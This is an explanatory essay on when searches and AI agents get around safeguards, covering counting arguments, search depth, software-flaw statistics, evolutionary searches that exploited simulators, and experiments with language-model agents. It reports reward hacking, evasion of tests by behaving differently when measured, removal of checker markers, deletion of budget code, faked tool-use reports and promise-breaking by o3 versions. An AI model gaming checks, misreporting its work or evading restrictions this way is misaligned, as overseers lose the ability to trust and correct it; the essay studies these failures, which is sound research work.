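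Turner first distinguishes Bensinger's claim from instrumental convergence, which is about most *goals*. Bensinger claimed that most *plans* that achieve one hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. Instrumental convergence can hold even when most successful plans are harmless. For example, an extra machine would help the job scheduler with almost any set of jobs, but if the company wants only three short jobs finished by Friday, hundreds of harmless schedules will do.

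The second point is about what the world decides and what the planner decides. Turner imagines standing in a long hallway with only a few minutes to spare. A one-way door at one end leads to apples, and a one-way door at the other leads to bananas. Nobody in that hallway can eat both fruits, however they think, but the hallway doesn't determine which fruit they choose. Similarly, the world determines which plans exist and how likely each is to succeed, and something else has to choose among them. According to Turner, people who say the danger lies in the task are assuming a particular rule for choosing:

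f(Plans) = the plan p with the highest SuccessProbability(p).

If a planner instead considers only safe plans, and its test of safety is correct, it will choose a safe plan with a lower chance of success. This reduction is called the *alignment tax*. The scheduler had a 98% chance of finishing its work under the cap and a 99.5% chance without it, so the tax was 1.5 percentage points. The size of the tax depends on the planner's environment, but the planner chooses whether to accept it.

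For some goals, no safe plan can succeed. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever, where the danger is in the task itself. For goals at the other extreme, safe plans are easy to find and the tax is zero, so any danger comes from how the planner chooses. Between these extremes, the danger depends on both the task and how the planner chooses. An honest system with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan that would probably succeed and keep looking for a safe one.

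Bensinger's thought experiment draws plans until one succeeds, without looking for the most likely to succeed. Turner replies that drawing plans by length and discarding the failures is also an assumption about how an AI chooses. A simple formula shows how much depends on it. Among successful plans,

odds of a dangerous plan = odds before discarding failures × (success rate of dangerous plans ÷ success rate of safe plans).

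Suppose dangerous plans succeed one time in 1,000 and safe plans one time in a million. If 1% of the plans drawn are dangerous, about 91% of the successful ones will be dangerous. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, about 9% of the successful ones will be. To predict which kind will dominate, we therefore need to know both the success rates and the share of drawn plans that are dangerous, which is set by the proposal distribution.

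Bensinger partly acknowledged this assumption. He argues next in the MIRI essay that current machine learning is on course to produce systems more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. The real disagreement is about that forecast. Turner allows that a weaker conjecture might be right, that optimizing hard for success may by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so numerous. Experiments on trained systems can provide evidence for or against this conjecture, because it is about what training tends to produce.

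A commenter on Turner's article thought the reply gave counting too little credit. The commenter's example was two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55% of them on one side, which explains why you won't manage to close the door when one side holds that many. A device that tracked every particle could in principle do so by opening and closing the door fast enough, but the explanation still holds. The commenter left open whether AI resembles the gas, but said that merely pointing out that safer distributions are possible does not settle the matter.

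Counting works for the gas because collisions keep mixing the particles, which makes the arrangements about equally likely. But training makes some kinds of plans far more likely than others, so we would need to know which kinds are more likely before we could use the count.

### Two ways of listing the same plans

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares this problem to Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random straight line from one point of the circle to another. The question is how likely the line is to be longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick a random point inside the circle as the line's midpoint. Each method chooses evenly over a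 different set of possibilities, and the question doesn't specify which method to use.

How often a search circumvents a safeguard depends on how it picks plans, as well as on how many of the plans circumvent it. Suppose the scheduler has exactly eight plans. Six run jobs A, B and C in different orders under the cap, one stops the counting program and runs everything, and one raises the cap and runs everything. A search that picks at random from a list of all eight will circumvent the cap 25% of the time. If the search instead first picks one of three commands at random (start a job, stop the counter, raise the cap) and then fills in the rest of the plan, it will circumvent the cap 67% of the time.

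Weighting plans by length doesn't remove the problem, because a plan's length depends on the language used to describe it. If "stop the counting program" takes 10 bits in one language and 20 in another, plans containing it are about 1,000 times as likely in the first. A plan's shortest description in one general-purpose programming language can be longer than its shortest description in another by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But even a 1,000-bit translator allows a plan's weight to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

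In the replies to the post, a defender of counting arguments said that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any distribution unless someone deliberately builds them in. The post's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet a selection process can easily make legs common. The author still accepts counting arguments as some evidence, but thinks they get weaker the less the hypothetical random draw resembles how people train these systems.

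An existing search already has a distribution of plans, so nobody has to pick one. The company could have its scheduler generate 30,000 independent candidates on a busy day and check them all. If none of them gets round the cap, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 candidates would. This assumes that the checkers can recognize a circumvention, and it applies only to that system with those tools on that kind of day. The result is also a poor guide to how often a circumvention will win, since a rare kind of plan can become common among the winners of a large search.

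### How many steps deep a search has to go

Plans that get around a safeguard are often rare because they take many steps. Suppose an agent has ten options at each step, and only one sequence of k steps gets around the safeguard. A search that tries every sequence may need 10ᵏ trials. At 1,000 trials a second, it would take up to 17 minutes to find a six-step plan and up to 32 years to find a 12-step one.

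Few practical searches are this blind. If the score improves after each correct step, the search can find each correct step before starting the next, and 12 steps take at most 120 trials. A trained model may also have learned which steps tend to follow others. If it gives the correct next step a 50% chance each time, it will produce the whole 12-step plan about once in 4,096 attempts.

Searches can also reuse parts of old plans. Suppose the agent has stored the first six steps, which give it administrator access to a computer, as a single action. The 12-step plan now has only seven steps, with 11 options at each.

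| Help available to the search | Approximate trials to find one 12-step plan |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Six steps stored as one action | 19,000,000 |
| A model that gives each correct step a 50% chance | 4,096 |
| A better score after every three correct steps | 4,000 |
| A better score after every correct step | 120 |
| A model that gives each correct step a 90% chance | 4 |

Finding the six stored steps takes up to a million trials, but the agent can spread that effort over every goal the stored action helps with. Instrumental convergence makes such reuse more likely. Arbital points out that when many goals lead to the same strategy, observers can expect that strategy without knowing the goal. A search that handles thousands of different tasks therefore has many chances to discover administrator access and to reuse it. However, storing the action adds an option at each step,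 which makes a blind search for any other 12-step plan about three times as long.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges explains that odds calculated for a whole sequence at once can mislead, because the number of possible sequences is little evidence of whether a search can improve by small steps. Some creationists calculate the chance of a protein assembling itself in one go and conclude that it could not have evolved. Gyges compares this to saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could produce one by modifying the other.

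Gyges uses this reasoning to argue against the view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, because developers change systems they already have and can study rather than drawing minds at random from a vast space. The same reasoning also means that rarity is not reassuring, since a way around a safeguard that almost never appears in random draws may still be easy to reach if each step towards it raises the score.

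Whether the score rises before a plan is complete depends on the safeguard. If the scheduler tries a schedule in which the counting program misses a few minutes of one job, its score goes up slightly, which can lead the search to try similar jobs. Stopping the program may take six steps, with no gain in score until the last. In the example where removing the cap took three days without any jobs, the first steps lowered the score, so a search that accepted only immediate improvements would abandon the plan. Evasion that can increase gradually is therefore likely to appear earlier than disabling a safeguard, which usually either works completely or fails. Some circumventions need almost no depth, as when an evolved program escaped its memory budget with what amounted to one edit.

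A longer plan is also more likely to contain a short circumvention. If a circumvention needs six particular steps in a row, about one in 10,500 random plans of 100 steps will contain it, again with ten options at each step. If the six steps only have to come in the right order, with any others in between, about 94% of plans will contain it. The 94% figure assumes that the steps in between are harmless. Many real ones would undo the work or alert somebody, so the true share would usually be much lower, but we still can't judge how rare a circumvention is from its depth alone.

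### Closed games and open domains

In noughts and crosses, a computer can settle such questions in moments by checking every possible game, because there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. If no game contains a forbidden kind of move, even the most thorough search won't find one.

*Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives two conditions for such checking to fail. The domain must be too large and irregular for people to search through all the best strategies, and its known rules must not let them prove that a given event is impossible. The entry ranks domains by richness, from the rules of noughts and crosses, through chess and Go, to the internet and the real world. It places real-world noughts and crosses above Go, although Go has vastly more positions. A player at a real table could bribe the opponent, which is not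 on any list of legal moves.

An agent that types commands is in an open domain. There are about 10⁹⁹ possible commands of just 50 characters, too many to check them all. Nearly all are nonsense that no sensible search would generate, so this count can't be used to estimate how common circumventions are.

Designers can still check every plan up to a certain length. With ten known actions, a computer could test all one million six-step plans in a model of the scheduler's surroundings. If none gets around the cap and the model is accurate, a search limited to six steps using those actions will not find a way around it either. This no longer holds when someone adds a tool that performs several old actions at once, because six steps may then accomplish what previously took 20.

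### Software flaws as a rough measure of density

Nobody has counted the circumventions available to a typical AI agent. Security researchers have counted something related, the software flaws that let someone do what the makers meant to prevent. They disagree about whether such flaws are sparse enough that repairing one noticeably reduces the number left, or so dense that an attacker will soon find another. Yudkowsky assumes that unwanted plans are dense in his story of an AI whose programmers keep patching its goal.

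Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), tried to tell from how fast people find flaws whether a program's supply of them is limited or effectively endless. In one standard model, a program starts with N flaws, and people find each remaining flaw at the same rate b. The number they find per unit of time is then N·b·e^(−bt), which falls as the supply runs out. Suppose one program starts with 100 flaws and another with 10,000, and people find 30 a year in each at first. After five years, they will be finding about 7 a year in the first program and still almost 30 in the second. A steady rate therefore suggests that the supply is effectively endless.

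Rescorla found that the data could not rule out a constant rate of flaw discovery over long periods. This does not show that flaws are dense, because data too noisy to reveal a decline would give the same result. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reports that Rescorla found no convincing decline for versions of Windows, Solaris and FreeBSD. The rate for a version of Red Hat Linux did fall, but other factors could have explained that.

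Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the system when the study began. People fixed or reported 39 of the 87 in the first two and a half years, 33 in the next two and a half and 15 in the last. Statistical tests also supported a decline, which suggests that the number of original flaws was limited. But that number fell slowly, and half of the original flaws lasted at least 2.6 years.

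The 87 flaws were spread over 10.1 million lines of code, or about one in every 117,000 lines. The density ranged from zero to 33 flaws per million lines across versions, and Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between how much code a version added or changed and how many flaws came with it. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the web browser Firefox. Both became more secure with age, although newer code was not necessarily safer than old code.

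All these studies count only the flaws that people found, and that number depends on how hard and how skilfully they looked. After a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL became public in 2014, its developers put far more work into it. By the end of 2016, they were making three times as many changes a month and had dealt with 91 flaws, so the count went up while the code was getting better. Ozment and Schechter had no data on how many people were looking for flaws in OpenBSD, so a decline in reports might partly mean that people had lost interest in its oldest code.

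AI systems that search code have now changed both the effort and the skill needed to find flaws. In 2026, OpenAI's tool Codex Security independently identified patterns matching four of six flaws that developers later fixed in one release of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. Rescorla showed that if every flaw is equally easy to find, the chance of someone rediscovering a flaw can't exceed the share of all flaws that people ever find. Frequent rediscovery therefore suggests that there are few flaws in total.

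However, four out of six is weak evidence, because with so few flaws the true rediscovery rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Some flaws are also easier to find than others, so two searches may both find the easy ones and miss a much larger number of hard ones. A more capable search could then find some of those hard flaws, making the total number of flaws appear to grow.

The number of flaws per program is also an imperfect guide to how many plans get around a safeguard for a given goal. Most flaws are useless for most goals. For example, a mistake in how an operating system displays fonts won't help the scheduler exceed its cap. A single useful flaw could appear in none of a search's candidate plans or in nearly all of them, depending on the proposal distribution. Flaw counts don't show how many steps a plan needs to use a flaw.

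The chance of finding a flaw in a safeguard also depends on what we count as part of it. If the counting program had 2,000 lines and the same density of reported flaws as the original OpenBSD code, the chance of finding a flaw in it over seven and a half years would be only about 2%. But the program relies on an operating system with millions of lines, and a flaw there could defeat it too.

The largest gap in these counts is that many circumventions don't need a flaw. If the scheduler persuades a manager to raise the cap, all the code still works as intended.

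## Evolutionary searches that exploited simulators and scoring programs

Evolutionary searches have found flaws in simulators and scoring programs while searching for something else, such as a creature that swims or a program that sorts numbers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 surprising results from more than 50 researchers, many of them cases of this kind. Newer searches, in which language models write the variations, have produced more such cases. However, an audit of one of these systems found many exploitable flaws that no program used.

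### Selection without a forecast

An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, such as designs for a walking robot. It runs each one, gives it a score called its fitness, and discards the low scorers. It then copies the high scorers with small random changes and repeats the cycle. The search needs no model of the simulator, the scoring program or any safeguard.

Suppose the job scheduler evolved a population of 100 schedules this way on busy days. A random change starts a job between two of the counting program's checks, so ten minutes of work go uncounted. At the cap's shadow price of 1.5 an hour, this adds 0.25 to the schedule's score. If that puts the schedule in the top half, and each schedule in the top half leaves two copies, the trick could spread to the whole population in seven rounds. Later changes that hide 20 minutes of work would spread the same way.

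A planner that relies on forecasts uses a flaw only if its model of the world predicts a benefit. An evolutionary search tries each candidate and keeps those that score well, so it can use a flaw that nobody has described. However, it also has to carry out every failed attempt. This matters little in a simulator but could be a serious problem where a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

Plans that need several unrewarded steps are harder, but not always impossible, for such a search to find. Richard Lenski and colleagues studied self-copying programs that could evolve logical operations, the most complex of which was checking whether two numbers are equal. About half the populations evolved it, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Some of the changes along the way lowered fitness, and two halved it.

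### Swimmers, distant moves and organisms that played dead

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks to swim. Some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. This works well for slow movements, but errors build up in fast ones.

A weight bouncing on a spring shows how such errors can create energy. If the weight oscillates at angular frequency ω and each time step lasts Δt, Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, although the true energy is constant. The energy grows by about 7% per swing when each swing takes 600 steps, and more than sixfold when it takes 20. Faster movement leaves fewer steps per swing, so selection for speed favoured twitching. Sims also found creatures that launched themselves into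 the air by touching two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision-handling error.

In a later simulator, the number of cells in a creature's body helped determine the length of the time step. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps longer. Their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and the force that pushed the cells back out made the creatures vibrate across the floor. Selection had in effect made the simulator less accurate, because its accuracy depended on a trait that could evolve.

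In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Selection counted only wins, so the network could evolve this tactic without representing its opponents' memory. The tactic did depend on being able to choose such distant squares, which was easy because the network's designers had used an exponential function to produce the coordinates.

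Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms included something closer to a safeguard. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations without also letting them evolve faster replication. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They seemed dead during the test, so the system did not delete them, and they replicated quickly outside it.

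Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the real one. Replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only part of the time. A mutant that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. It had to pass only once, because its exact copies could then spread untested. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors, so behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped.

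### What happened after repairs

After the first repair, Ofria's organisms changed in a way that fits the nearest unblocked strategy argument, which Arbital supported mainly with an invented story. Lehman and colleagues also report that Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures by rewarding the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then rewarded the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures became long poles that fell head first and swung their feet into the air, which improved their scores nearly tenfold without any jumping.

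William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

In other cases, repairing the flaw was enough. After Sims fixed the simulator, creatures evolved realistic ways of moving. In the video game NERO, a bug let robots evolve a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls. Once the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. These examples support the argument that search can find such exploits, but they don't show how often a repair leads to another one.

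### Language models as the source of variation

Random changes to a program usually break it. In newer searches, a language model reads a program and its score and writes a new one, so more of the new versions work. The model may also understand the scoring software, which makes it harder to rule out that an exploit was deliberate.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such a search to reduce the memory that language models need for long texts. A model normally stores data about every part of the text it has read. The evolved programs chose which data to keep, and in the final test they had to discard 88%. They were scored on how well the model could still answer questions about the text.

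Two of four runs reported a score of 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model that kept everything. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, checked what the two programs had kept, and found that neither had discarded anything. The language model had deleted the few characters of code that cut a ranked list down to the permitted length. The surrounding software relied on each program to stay within that length, and the scoring program didn't check.

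With the budget enforced, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best program from the wider project scored 84.6 under the same budget, so even it would have lost to a program that ignored the budget. The first condition for circumvention held, and one small edit was enough to meet the others.

A longer run made the same kind of change in code that was supposed to be off limits. By round 1,073, its best program stayed within a slightly looser budget and scored 90.7. By round 1,264, a program that kept everything and scored 95.6 had replaced it. Comments in the original code said not to edit the step that applied the budget, but the search software didn't enforce them and the language model's instructions didn't mention them. Poudel and colleagues now recommend enforcing the boundaries of the editable code and rejecting any over-budget output before it is scored.

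In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiments (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), instructions did forbid the change. The system's coding agents rewrite their own software, and an archive stores the working versions. In one experiment, the researchers tried to correct a fault in which the language model wrote text that looked like tool use, including invented results, without running the tool. For example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

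To detect when a model was only imitating tool use, the agents' software added special markers to its records whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, a checker flagged it as imitation. Agents could score up to 2 points, half for avoiding imitation and half for using tools every time they called the model. After only two modifications, one lineage scored the full 2 points by removing the markers, so the checker could no longer detect imitation even though it still occurred. The best agent that hadn't exploited the checker scored 1.67 and had partly corrected the problem.

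A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a structured format, so the change may have been ordinary tidying that selection happened to reward. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, but the agents may have inferred that the markers were important from the instruction to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues also report that agents exploited the score more often when the checking code was visible to them.

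Users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, have had similar problems. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Each experiment had a scoring function that AlphaEvolve could not edit. One program got around this by defining its own kind of list and redefining "length" for it. This worked because the scoring code relied on objects that the programs supplied.

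Another user said that AlphaEvolve had often been "cheating" when it seemed to be doing well. A third said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". The developers had compiled a list of known exploits, and a second AI system checked each experiment against it before the search began. This caught many common exploits, but new ones still appeared during the searches. Users therefore often ran a short trial, inspected the results and revised the score before starting a search lasting several days. The effort was still worthwhile, and the participants published several papers.

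### Openings that programs left alone

A search does not always exploit an available flaw. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) audited 90 runs in which language models evolved programs for packing items into bins or scheduling work in a factory. The scoring program tested each candidate on cases the models could not see. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 produced error messages that revealed where the scoring program was stored. No candidate used that location or read files outside its own temporary folder, and none of the models' recorded reasoning mentioned the scoring program's file.

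The 120 exposures were not independent, because several could occur in the same run and only three language models were involved. If they had been independent, zero uses would put the rate below 2.5% with 95% confidence. Also, in one of the three systems tested, a model saw an error message only if the search later reused the failed program. For both reasons, the true rate could be higher, but the result is still good evidence that exposing a scoring program doesn't always lead to an exploit.

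In two runs, models used error messages in a way the researchers had not intended. Peng and colleagues had removed the models' tool for running experiments in these runs to measure how much it helped. In one run, a program tested about 150 packing rules on cases it had generated itself, then deliberately failed and put the rules' ranking in the error message. This restored some of the model's ability to experiment. In the other run, a program returned its internal counters. Neither program revealed any hidden cases. In three other instances, models with the experiment tool tried and failed to reconstruct the hidden cases from their scores.

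The same project also produced a clear exploit in a separate set of runs on discovering equations. One problem involved population growth with a regular cycle whose frequency was hard to determine. In one run, the models had no direct access to the training data, but an error message revealed where the scoring program was stored. Later programs searched the task's folder, loaded the training data and returned their calculations in error messages. The run's three groups of programs regularly exchanged their best results, so the frequency found this way spread to the other two groups.

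Peng and colleagues shortened the error messages, blocked programs that tried to open files, and then replaced the runs in that configuration. In the new runs, 14 submissions tried to extract values from the evaluation, and all failed. In another run, with the experiment tool available, a model's script searched the computer for the scoring program and tried to load it, despite instructions to stay inside its folder. The attempt failed, and the model didn't try again.

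The difference between the two sets of runs may reflect how much the hidden information could improve the score. In the packing and factory tasks, the models knew how the hidden cases were generated, so they could create similar ones. For the growth equation, programs that left the frequency for the scoring software to fit did little better than predicting the average, so the data offered a large gain. This explanation would fit the first condition for circumvention, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and Peng and colleagues did not set out to test it.

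Searches can also add restrictions. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve the software that another model used to call tools and carry out tasks. The best version raised the average score from 29.7 to 46.3 on 448 tasks that the search had not used. It included features that removed passwords and similar credentials and guarded against sending emails that should have remained drafts. Like an exploit, a guard that prevents serious mistakes can survive selection because it raises the score. The gains on unused tasks make it unlikely that the software was merely fitted to the tasks used in the search, but they don't rule out exploits of the grading, since both sets of tasks used the same graders.

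### Flawed scores and actual restrictions

Many of these cases involved a flawed score or simulator and no safeguard. For instance, an evolutionary search found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert and used it to raise the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, without bypassing any limit on its actions. Such cases are evidence that selection can find unexpected ways to raise a score, but not that it would have bypassed a safeguard.

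GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software, produced some programs that evaded a limit and one that damaged the means of scoring. In one project, the score penalized programs that used too much processor time, and the search returned programs that slept forever and so used almost none. In another, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers. With nothing to compare the output against, the scoring software gave perfect marks to that program and others in the population.

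The cases below involved a restriction that somebody had imposed:

| Case | Restriction | How the search got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ofria's organisms | A test that deleted faster replicators | Evaded it by behaving differently during the test |
| GenProg | A limit on processor time | Evaded it by waiting without computing |
| A robot arm with a disabled gripper | The gripper could not open or close | Undid it by hitting a box in a way that forced the gripper open |
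| Poudel and colleagues | A memory budget | Disabled it by deleting the step that applied it |
| Zhang and colleagues | A checker that relied on markers | Disabled it by removing the markers |
| Peng and colleagues, equation discovery | No direct access to training data | Evaded it by finding and reading the file |

None of these searches changed what a restriction required, for example by getting someone to approve a larger budget. Several of the restrictions were also weak. The memory budget depended on a step inside the program that the search was rewriting, the markers were in code that the agents could edit, and the training data were in a readable file. Breaking these restrictions was easier than stopping a separate, protected counting program would be. Ofria's test was stronger evidence because it ran outside the organisms, which could not alter it. They still evaded it twice, because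 it measured them in a different setting from the one where they normally replicated.

### Cases without a denominator

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose their 32 cases from the 90 submissions. Nobody knows how many experiments those researchers had run, so the rate of surprises worth submitting is also unknown. It would be 1% if they had run 9,000 experiments and 0.01% if they had run 900,000. Some of the surprises were valid solutions rather than exploits.

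Exploits also go unreported because researchers usually fix the bug, run the experiment again and publish only the final result. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers in the field know the problem well, although it rarely appears in papers. The examples in the collection are more striking than a typical experiment, but things go wrong more often than the ordinary literature shows.

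Even one well-documented case can disprove a claim that something never happens. Ofria's organisms show that evading a test requires neither an intention to deceive nor a model of the test. The evidence is stronger than a typical anecdote because the organisms' behaviour changed in response when Ofria changed the inputs.

The newer studies provide some counts, but only for narrower questions. Two exploits in four runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. All four runs also started from the same program and lacked the same check, so they provide little evidence about searches in general. The AlphaEvolve study covers more than 2,300 experiments but describes exploits as "common" and "frequent", which could mean many different rates.

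Calculating a useful rate of exploitation would require counting both the searches that could have found an exploit and those that used one. Someone would also have to inspect the winning programs, including those with unremarkable scores. Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because two programs did almost as well as a model with no memory limit. A program that kept 30% of the data instead of the permitted 12% might have scored well enough to win without raising suspicion.

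## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent, unlike an evolutionary search, can read an instruction or make a promise. So researchers can give it a task that conflicts with a stated restriction and change one thing at a time, such as what information it has about its score, how much training it has had, or how long it reasons before acting.

Much of the search in these experiments happens before the agent starts work. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, a program called a grader or verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each round changes the proposal distribution from which the next round's attempts are drawn, so a kind of plan that was rare at first can become the usual one. Best-of-n sampling also favours high-scoring plans, but it leaves the proposal distribution unchanged and can make a plan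 at most n times as likely.

### A promise that conflicts with the task

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete their task only by breaking the promise. The agents were versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run for capabilities, without safety training. A version from late in the run broke the promise in about 87% of attempts.

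They then made two copies of this version and trained each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. In about 300 attempts each, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%.

Both copies had the same task and the same promise, so the first three conditions for circumvention should have held about equally. The experiment changed the fourth condition, or at least the model's beliefs about it, by teaching only one copy that its grader rewards honesty. That belief prevented most of the promise-breaking, even though the same copy had also learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task.

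The good behaviour therefore depended on what the model believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and warn that it may generalize badly where there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool. An agent that keeps its promises because it expects a reward may have no reason to keep them when it doesn't expect one.

The promise was also a weak safeguard, because nothing in the agent's environment enforced it. The result is good evidence that a model can ignore a stated restriction to finish a task. It is weaker evidence about restrictions that a separate program enforces, such as the job scheduler's cap, because the agent would also have to find a way around them that works.

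One alternative explanation is that the documents changed more than the belief about the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty makes a model more honest in general. This would affect both copies, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The researchers tried to match the two sets of documents in length, tone and variety, but accept that an unnoticed difference could still favour one authority over the other.

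Earlier experiments described only one authority's preference at a time, which made it unclear whom a model was trying to please. A model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and then follow the grader to please users. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, and adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

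### Early and late in the same training run

An earlier version of o3 was much less sensitive to what its grader wanted:

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Gaps in percentage points can mislead when rates are close to 0% or 100%, so Højmark and colleagues generally prefer to compare odds. Swapping the documents multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Each rate is based on about 300 attempts, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

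They also tested preferences unrelated to honesty, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Both work the same way in Python, the language used in these tests, so the choice mainly shows whose preference the model follows. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some sets.

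The gaps changed comparatively little in comparisons that left out the grader, such as users against European law. If a later version had simply learned the documents better, those gaps should also have grown.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short Python tasks, with at least 280 samples per condition, the method identified the right authority each time. They also compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

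The comparison of early and late versions comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), written by a participant in a training course, looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This kind of training therefore doesn't always make a model follow its grader, and two models are too few to estimate how often it does.

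### How an unrewarded habit can spread

Training can make a habit more common even if the grader never rewards the habit itself. Suppose the job scheduler's model ignores an approval step in 20% of its attempts, and the grader checks only whether the jobs are finished. Attempts that ignore the step succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest, because waiting for approval takes time.

Out of 100 attempts, 12 succeed while ignoring the step and 32 succeed while respecting it, so 27% of the successful attempts ignore it. If each round of training simply copied the successful attempts, the share of attempts that ignore the step would rise from 20% to 27% after one round, 65% after five and 94% after ten.

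The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this change. Ignoring other changes that training may cause, it is

change in the average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward.

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the trait and the reward rise and fall together. In the example, it is 0.032 and the average reward is 0.44, which gives the same rise of 7 percentage points. If ignoring the step usually set off an alarm and ended the work, the covariance would be negative and the habit would become rarer.

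*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on a simple artificial policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The researchers made a trait correlate with quality, though the trait itself had no effect on the reward. Traits became more common when they correlated with higher reward and rarer when they correlated with lower reward. This is close to what the mathematics requires, so the experiment mainly confirms that a standard training algorithm behaves as expected. It doesn't show which traits accompany high reward in real training.

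Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for misaligned behaviour, worked with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The researchers confirmed the framework in experiments with different training pipelines and models.

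Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which presents a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The variety of training environments might affect which strategies a model learns. If a developer divides 10,000 training attempts among ten environments, the model gets 1,000 attempts in each, which may be enough to learn a separate set of habits for each environment. With 1,000 environments, it gets only ten attempts in each. But in both cases, the model can practice a general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, in all 10,000 attempts.

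In the *Physics of RL* model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. When initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking dominates from those where it doesn't. If the slope were 1, for instance, a strategy that started out ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety to dominate.

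The toy model gives a reason to expect reward-seeking to spread, but careful work is also useful in every environment. Reading the instructions properly helps with coding, scheduling and answering email, so varied training should favour careful work too. Whether pleasing the grader scores higher than doing the work well depends partly on how often the grader makes mistakes.

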